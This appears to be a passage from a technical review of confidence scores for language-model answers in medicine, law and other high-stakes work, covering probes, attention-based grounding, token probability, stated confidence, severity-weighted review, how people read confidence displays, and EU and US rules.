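| New subject or answer format | Compare the scorer with token probability and length on labelled answers from the new task, then set a new threshold | Probe directions often transfer poorly |
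| New or updated model | Refit any scorer that uses internal states, and revalidate a proxy-based scorer | Internal coordinates have no shared meaning, and the model's writing and errors may differ |
| New document collection | Plant documents with known falsehoods and count the false answers that the system accepts | The model can copy a false statement with high confidence |
| Training or selection with the score | Measure the error rate among high-scoring answers with fresh labels | High scores may have lost their link to correctness |

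A provider can update a model without changing its name. A team can sometimes detect this by running a fixed set of questions at regular intervals with greedy decoding. If many answers change while the settings stay the same, the team should repeat the checks it would run on a new model.

Monitoring the scores alone can miss a rise in errors. In the example above, the system first accepted 740 answers, 20 of them wrong. After a change of domain, it might still accept 740 answers but with 70 of them wrong, raising the error rate from 2.7% to 9.5%. A shift in the distribution of scores is a reason to investigate, but a stable distribution is little evidence that the error rate has stayed the same. The overall share of wrong answers may also have changed, in which case the scores need recalibrating even if they still rank answers as well as before.

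The labelled sample has to contain enough errors. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of about ±0.06, which is precise enough to detect a drop to 0.60 but not one to 0.77. If 10% of answers are wrong, finding 100 errors takes about 1,000 labelled answers. A smaller sample can rule out a complete failure. Without at least that, a team has no measured basis for accepting answers from the new domain without review.

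## Confidence scores in medicine, law and other high-stakes work

Most of the evidence on how confidence scores behave in high-stakes work comes from medicine. Nearly all of the medical evidence is based on exam questions, which have a full patient history and an agreed answer. Real cases often lack both.

### Hidden-state probes on medical questions

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests how well a linear probe works on different kinds of medical text. The researchers paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with its right answer and one wrong answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to abbreviated clinical notes. They then asked four open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whether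 each answer was medically correct, and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

On new questions in textbook style, the probe had a mean AUROC of 0.775. The table shows how much its AUROC fell when the input changed.

| Change | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Specialties absent from training | 0.03 |
| Another writing style | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
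| MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of those questions in MedQA's format barely changed AUROC (0.559 against 0.561), so Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way exam writers compose wrong options matters more than the format. A hospital's own questions could differ from the training set in equally subtle ways.

P(true), the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct, can be computed without access to hidden states. It did as well as the probe on the two larger models and 0.04 to 0.05 worse on the two smaller ones. Agreement with three extra samples did worse than the probe on all four models.

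The design limits these results in two ways. The models judged answers that exam writers had composed and Claude had reworded, rather than their own answers. The researchers also reported results for the layer that scored best on the test questions, which tends to inflate AUROC.

The probe's raw scores were badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.135, still above the 0.05 that Mishra and colleagues treat as well calibrated. But the final test used only about 100 examples per condition. If those were split evenly into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would typically show an ECE of about 0.1, so the test was too small to tell whether the rescaled scores met the 0.05 threshold.

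*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* offers better evidence for the layer trajectory. Its method, PULSE, measures the angles and distances between hidden states at successive layers for each step of a model's reasoning. A small network trained on 1,173 medical questions uses these measurements to estimate whether the step contains a factual error. The table gives AUROC on new medical questions and on biology questions that were not used in training.

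| Score | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | Qwen2.5-7B, biology | Llama-3.1-8B, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.604 | 0.530 | 0.484 | 0.609 |
| Chain-of-Embedding (CoE-C) | 0.656 | 0.602 | 0.644 | 0.726 |
| ReProbe, a probe on the hidden states themselves | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.679 | 0.741 |
| PULSE | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.793 |

On medical questions, the shape of the hidden states' trajectory was barely more useful than the hidden states themselves. On biology questions, its advantage grew to about 0.05, which is some of the better evidence that trajectory features can transfer to new questions. However, biology is close to medicine, and the questions were again multiple choice.

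PULSE uses its score to decide when the model should look something up. On difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.3% to 58.8%, with three lookups per question. Looking something up at every step gave 53.9%, with 4.4 lookups per question. GPT-5.1 wrote the reference material, so part of the gain comes from giving a small model facts from a much stronger one. The comparison between the two lookup policies is still fair because both used the same material.

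### Attention scores on clinical summaries and images

Doctors also use language models to summarise conversations and reports. The main question there is grounding. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, measured this with attention weights on 1,662 doctor–patient dialogues and 1,603 radiology reports. Their program averages each generated token's attention over all layers and heads. It then adds up the averages within each source sentence and keeps the largest total:

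c_t = max over source sentences S of Σ ā_t(i), for tokens i in S

A summary sentence's score is the mean or maximum of its tokens' scores. In one example, the lowest-scoring sentence said that the doctor had emphasised the need for further investigation, but the dialogue contained no such statement. Because the formula adds up weights, a long source sentence can score higher than a short one even if each of its tokens gets no more attention.

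The attention score separated supported sentences from the rest with an AUROC of 0.767 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has had medical training, and 0.586 for Qwen3-8B, a general model. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to medical training, but the models also come from different generations of the Qwen family, and two models are too few to separate the causes. A much simpler score, the similarity between embeddings of the summary sentence and the closest source sentence, reached 0.764 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and 0.697 for Qwen3-8B. The attention score was barely better than this for the first model and clearly worse for the second. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the labels, which the researchers checked by hand on 100 passages.

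Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of fully supported ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. Withholding 60% raised it to 80.4%, so about one in five of the remaining sentences still lacked full support.

*MAGIC* (2026) presents a method for questions about medical images and reports that the complete attention map detected hallucinations poorly. Separating attention to the image from attention to the text worked much better, and combining the two gave the best AUROC in all six pairings of model and dataset. *Reverse Probing* (2026) passes finished clinical summaries through a frozen model and trains a classifier on the model's internal states to find unsupported passages. This took under 20 minutes, compared with seven to eight hours for methods that generate new text.

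These studies all used existing questions or records, and none was a field trial. There is no known published trial of a structural score in a clinic or law office. Yan and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "feasibility, not readiness".

### Token probability and stated confidence in medicine

Simpler scores have been tested on more models, including commercial ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions and compared the probability of the chosen letter with the confidence each model stated. The table shows AUROC for four of the models.

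| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Token probability did better for all nine models. At the threshold that best separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers, 98% of the answers above it were correct, and 66% of those below. But the researchers chose that threshold using the same questions, and about 36 wrong answers still scored above it. The score can also fail in other languages. On an exam from mainland China, its AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

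GPT-4o's token probabilities had a low Brier score of 0.09, mostly because the model was right 89% of the time, not because the probabilities identified which answers were wrong. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.89 would have scored 0.098, almost as low.

The stated confidence of newer models is more useful. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, 100 in each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average ECE across specialties (0.060), with an accuracy of 88.6%. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.063 and an accuracy of 91.1%. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, at 90.4%, but its ECE was 0.094 because it was overconfident.

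Mean ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of at least about 0.02, and picking the best and worst of 20 specialties exaggerates the range. Still, an average across specialties can hide a weak one. A model that always states 90% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to interpret that score as at least one confidently wrong answer in ten.

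A model's stated confidence can be useless when the question is about an image. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports on three models' detection of wrist fractures in children's X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o was more confident when wrong (65.4 on average) than when right (56.1). All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

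### Confidence in law and cybersecurity

Structural signals have been measured less in law. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* applied its medical scorer to 1,101 law questions without retraining it. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 42.2% with 2.4 lookups per question, compared with 40.0% accuracy and 4.5 lookups when the model looked something up at every step. More than half the answers were still wrong. The scorer's selection of lookups was evidently adequate, but the test did not measure AUROC or compare the scorer with lookups at random steps. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026) also uses a model's internal signals to make legal classification more reliable.

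The clearest legal result on stated confidence comes from *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which uses CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks the holding, or legal ruling, of the cited case. In a 1,000-item pilot, some items offered no correct holding, so GPT-6 Luna should have declined to choose. It picked a holding in 60% of those items, with a mean stated confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models. Rejecting answers with a stated confidence below 0.90 reduced its wrong picks to about the level achieved with a decision model as a check, but finding that threshold requires labelled cases.

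Structural confidence estimates have also been tested in cybersecurity, where Li and colleagues found that estimates from hidden states modestly outperformed a strong baseline. However, a catalogue lookup would show whether each identifier in those tests exists. A lawyer can likewise catch an invented case by searching a case database. That search does not show whether a real case has been cited for something the court never held, so a confidence score could be more useful for catching that error.

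### Severity: a triage example

All these measures treat every wrong answer alike. *A roadmap for medical large language models* points out that clinical errors have unequal consequences for patients and resources.

Suppose two systems each advise the same 1,000 patients on how urgently they need care. Each system advises 900 correctly, sends 80 to an emergency department unnecessarily, and tells 20 with an emergency to wait. Each gives 80 of its errors lower confidence scores than every right answer, and the other 20 higher scores than every right answer. Reviewers check the 80 lowest-scoring answers from each system. An unnecessary visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 100.

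| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers catch | 60 unnecessary visits, 20 missed emergencies | 80 unnecessary visits |
| Errors that get through | 20 unnecessary visits | 20 missed emergencies |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Error rate among unreviewed answers | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Remaining harm | 20 units | 2,000 units |

Right and wrong answers fall in the same order in both systems. If the confidence scores are also the same, the two systems have equal AUROC, AURC, ECE and Brier scores. Review removes 99% of the harm in System A but only 4% in System B.

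To detect the difference, an evaluation has to record the kind of error as well as its presence. A system can then estimate a probability p_k for each kind of error k with harm E_k, and send an answer to review when

Σ p_k · E_k > cost of a review

Suppose an unnecessary visit counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed emergency as 100, and reviewing an answer as 0.5. Two answers each have a 95% chance of being right. If the first answer's remaining 5% is all risk of an unnecessary visit, its expected harm is 0.05. If the second's is 4% risk of an unnecessary visit and 1% risk of a missed emergency, its expected harm is 1.04. Only the second needs checking, although both would get the same ordinary confidence score.

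The weights are a value judgement that clinicians and patients may dispute. The probabilities of severe errors are also hard to estimate because such errors are rare. If 2% of answers miss an emergency, finding 20 of these errors takes about 1,000 labelled answers.

### Omissions, unanswerable questions and rare groups

A confidence score also applies only to what the model wrote. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, every sentence in it can still be true and well grounded, and the score can't reflect the omission because there are no tokens to measure. The attention links that Yan and colleagues compute could help find omissions, though they did not test this. A program could use the links to list the source sentences that no part of the summary draws on. Most of these would be unimportant, so the program would still need some way to recognise an allergy.

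Confidence scores may also mislead when a question has no good answer, because a high probability can mean only that one option is less implausible than the others. The probabilities of four options always add up to 1, even when all four are wrong, and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give the top option a probability of 0.71, and so do logits of 12, 10, 10 and 10.

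Griot and colleagues (2025) built MetaMedQA, a benchmark that includes such questions, and argued that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of their own knowledge, needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark with two newer models on 1,373 items.

| | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
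| Mean stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Recognised that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised an unanswerable question | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The larger model ranked its answers well and was fairly well calibrated, yet it failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions. A good AUROC therefore does not guarantee that a model will notice an unanswerable question, although these results do not support the broad claim that models lack metacognition. Removing information does not reliably lower confidence either. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that when clinical information was missing from exam questions, confident errors rose substantially while the models' confidence hardly changed.

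Structural signals might help detect ambiguous medical questions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) found that clear and ambiguous questions are linearly separable in a model's hidden states, and proposed a small probe to tell them apart. A system could use one score for whether the question can be answered and another for whether the answer is right, and ask the patient for more detail when the first score is low.

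The little evidence available on rare groups is encouraging. Mishra and colleagues found that their probe ranked answers about rare diseases at least as well as those about common ones in all 16 combinations of model and writing style. They suggest that distinctive vocabulary makes right and wrong answers easier to separate. But they identified rare diseases by keyword and so missed cases that describe a condition without naming it, which may be the hardest to diagnose. The probe's AUROC also varied by specialty, from 0.710 in rheumatology to 0.859 in nephrology. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models and found that reliability also depended on the specialty and the type of question.

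### How people respond to a displayed confidence

Even an accurate score helps only if people use it well. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

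Wording can also affect decisions about health. Boie and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) as evidence that expressing uncertainty reduces over-reliance. Participants answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. The participants were members of the public, so doctors might respond differently.

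Confidence phrases are less precise than numbers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined earlier surveys into a table of 115 phrases, averaging 336 human ratings each. They then fitted a second set of values so that the phrases would predict whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct.

| Phrase | Average human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
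|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

People on average take "very likely" as stronger than "I think", but the fitted values put them in the opposite order. The fitted values are not observed accuracies, so a value of 0.000 for "likely" does not mean that every answer containing the word was wrong. The method averages over all the phrases in a response and was fitted on only 300 questions per dataset. Stronger evidence of the mismatch comes from the mathematics problems in GSM8K, where ranking GPT-4o's answers by the human readings gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. Duan and colleagues also note that readings differ between fields and cultures, which an average hides. A display that shows "very likely (about 85%)" leaves less room for misreading, provided the number is calibrated.

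A good confidence score can also make people check less. When Bentegeac and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers by token probability, about one in 50 high-scoring answers was wrong. Someone who has just read 49 correct answers has little reason to examine the next one closely, and if it is wrong, it will still have a high score.

Warnings can also make readers less careful with unmarked sentences. HuatuoGPT wrote 3,000 passages in the summarisation experiment, and 1,150 of them lacked full support. Flagging the 600 lowest-scoring passages would mark about 492 of these and leave 658 unmarked. A doctor who notices 60% of the problems without flags would find 690. With flags, a doctor who notices all 492 marked problems would also need to find 198 of the unmarked ones, or 30%, to do equally well. If the flags make the doctor so relaxed about unmarked text that this share drops below 30%, the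 doctor will notice fewer problems than without them. AUROC cannot show whether flags help or harm, because that depends on how the reader responds to them.

### What EU and US rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act does not require high-risk systems to give a confidence score for each answer. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. A confidence display could support this oversight or increase the bias.

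The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers emergency patient triage, systems that help courts research or apply the law, and the many medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The provision on courts does not cover a private lawyer's research tool. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as adopted, applies its duties for high-risk systems to triage and court systems from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so developers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

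In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from being classed as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A link to the supporting sentence in a patient's record might meet this condition, but a score of 0.93 alone would not. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

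In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on software that counts as a medical device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The nonbinding guidance recommends that developers report performance for relevant subgroups as well as overall. In principles issued in 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators also asked developers to consider how the person and the AI perform together, which a test of the confidence score alone cannot measure.

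### Ordering a queue, adding a warning and releasing answers

The evidence a team needs before using a confidence score depends on what happens when the score is wrong. If people will review every answer, a poor score only delays their finding some errors. To justify ordering the review queue by a score, a team has to show on its own cases that reviewers find harmful errors sooner than they would with the existing order, or with a score that takes less compute. The score doesn't have to be calibrated if the team only needs an order, but the order should also reflect severity, because a 2% risk of a missed emergency deserves attention before a 20% risk of an unnecessary visit.

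Structural scores come closest to meeting this standard. None of the 20 sentences that HuatuoGPT's attention score ranked lowest was fully supported, though embedding similarity did equally well. Gabriel and Wang recommend using first-token confidence in a similar way, as a first check that takes little compute and can trigger a lookup or human review. They advise calibrating the threshold for each field and reporting error rates at several thresholds. However, if reviewers regularly run out of time before finishing the queue, the system in effect releases the remaining answers unreviewed.

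A warning changes how people read, so a team has to test it on people. The team should give the same cases to two groups of similar professionals, show the warnings to only one group, and compare the harm from their final decisions. It has to include some wrong answers that the method scores as confident, and count errors in unmarked cases separately, to find out whether the warnings make people less careful when there isn't one. The test should also run long enough for users to get used to the warnings. None of the structural methods above has been tested this way.

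A team that releases answers without review needs the strongest evidence, because nobody will catch a confident error before it reaches the user. The team must establish an upper limit on the rate of severe errors among released answers, using new cases from the setting where the system will be used, with separate limits for the groups at greatest risk. Ruling out a severe-error rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 released answers with no severe errors. The team also needs a way to detect omissions and unanswerable questions, and must repeat the test when the model changes.

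The published results fall well short of this. Mishra and colleagues consider an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 insufficient for monitoring the safety of a system that patients use, and most of the structural scores above are in that range or below it. GPT-4o's token probabilities did better on exam questions with four or five options, but 2% of the answers above the best threshold were wrong. Diagnosis from scratch is harder. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports that researchers who tested 21 models concluded that nobody should rely on them for diagnosis without a medical professional's supervision.
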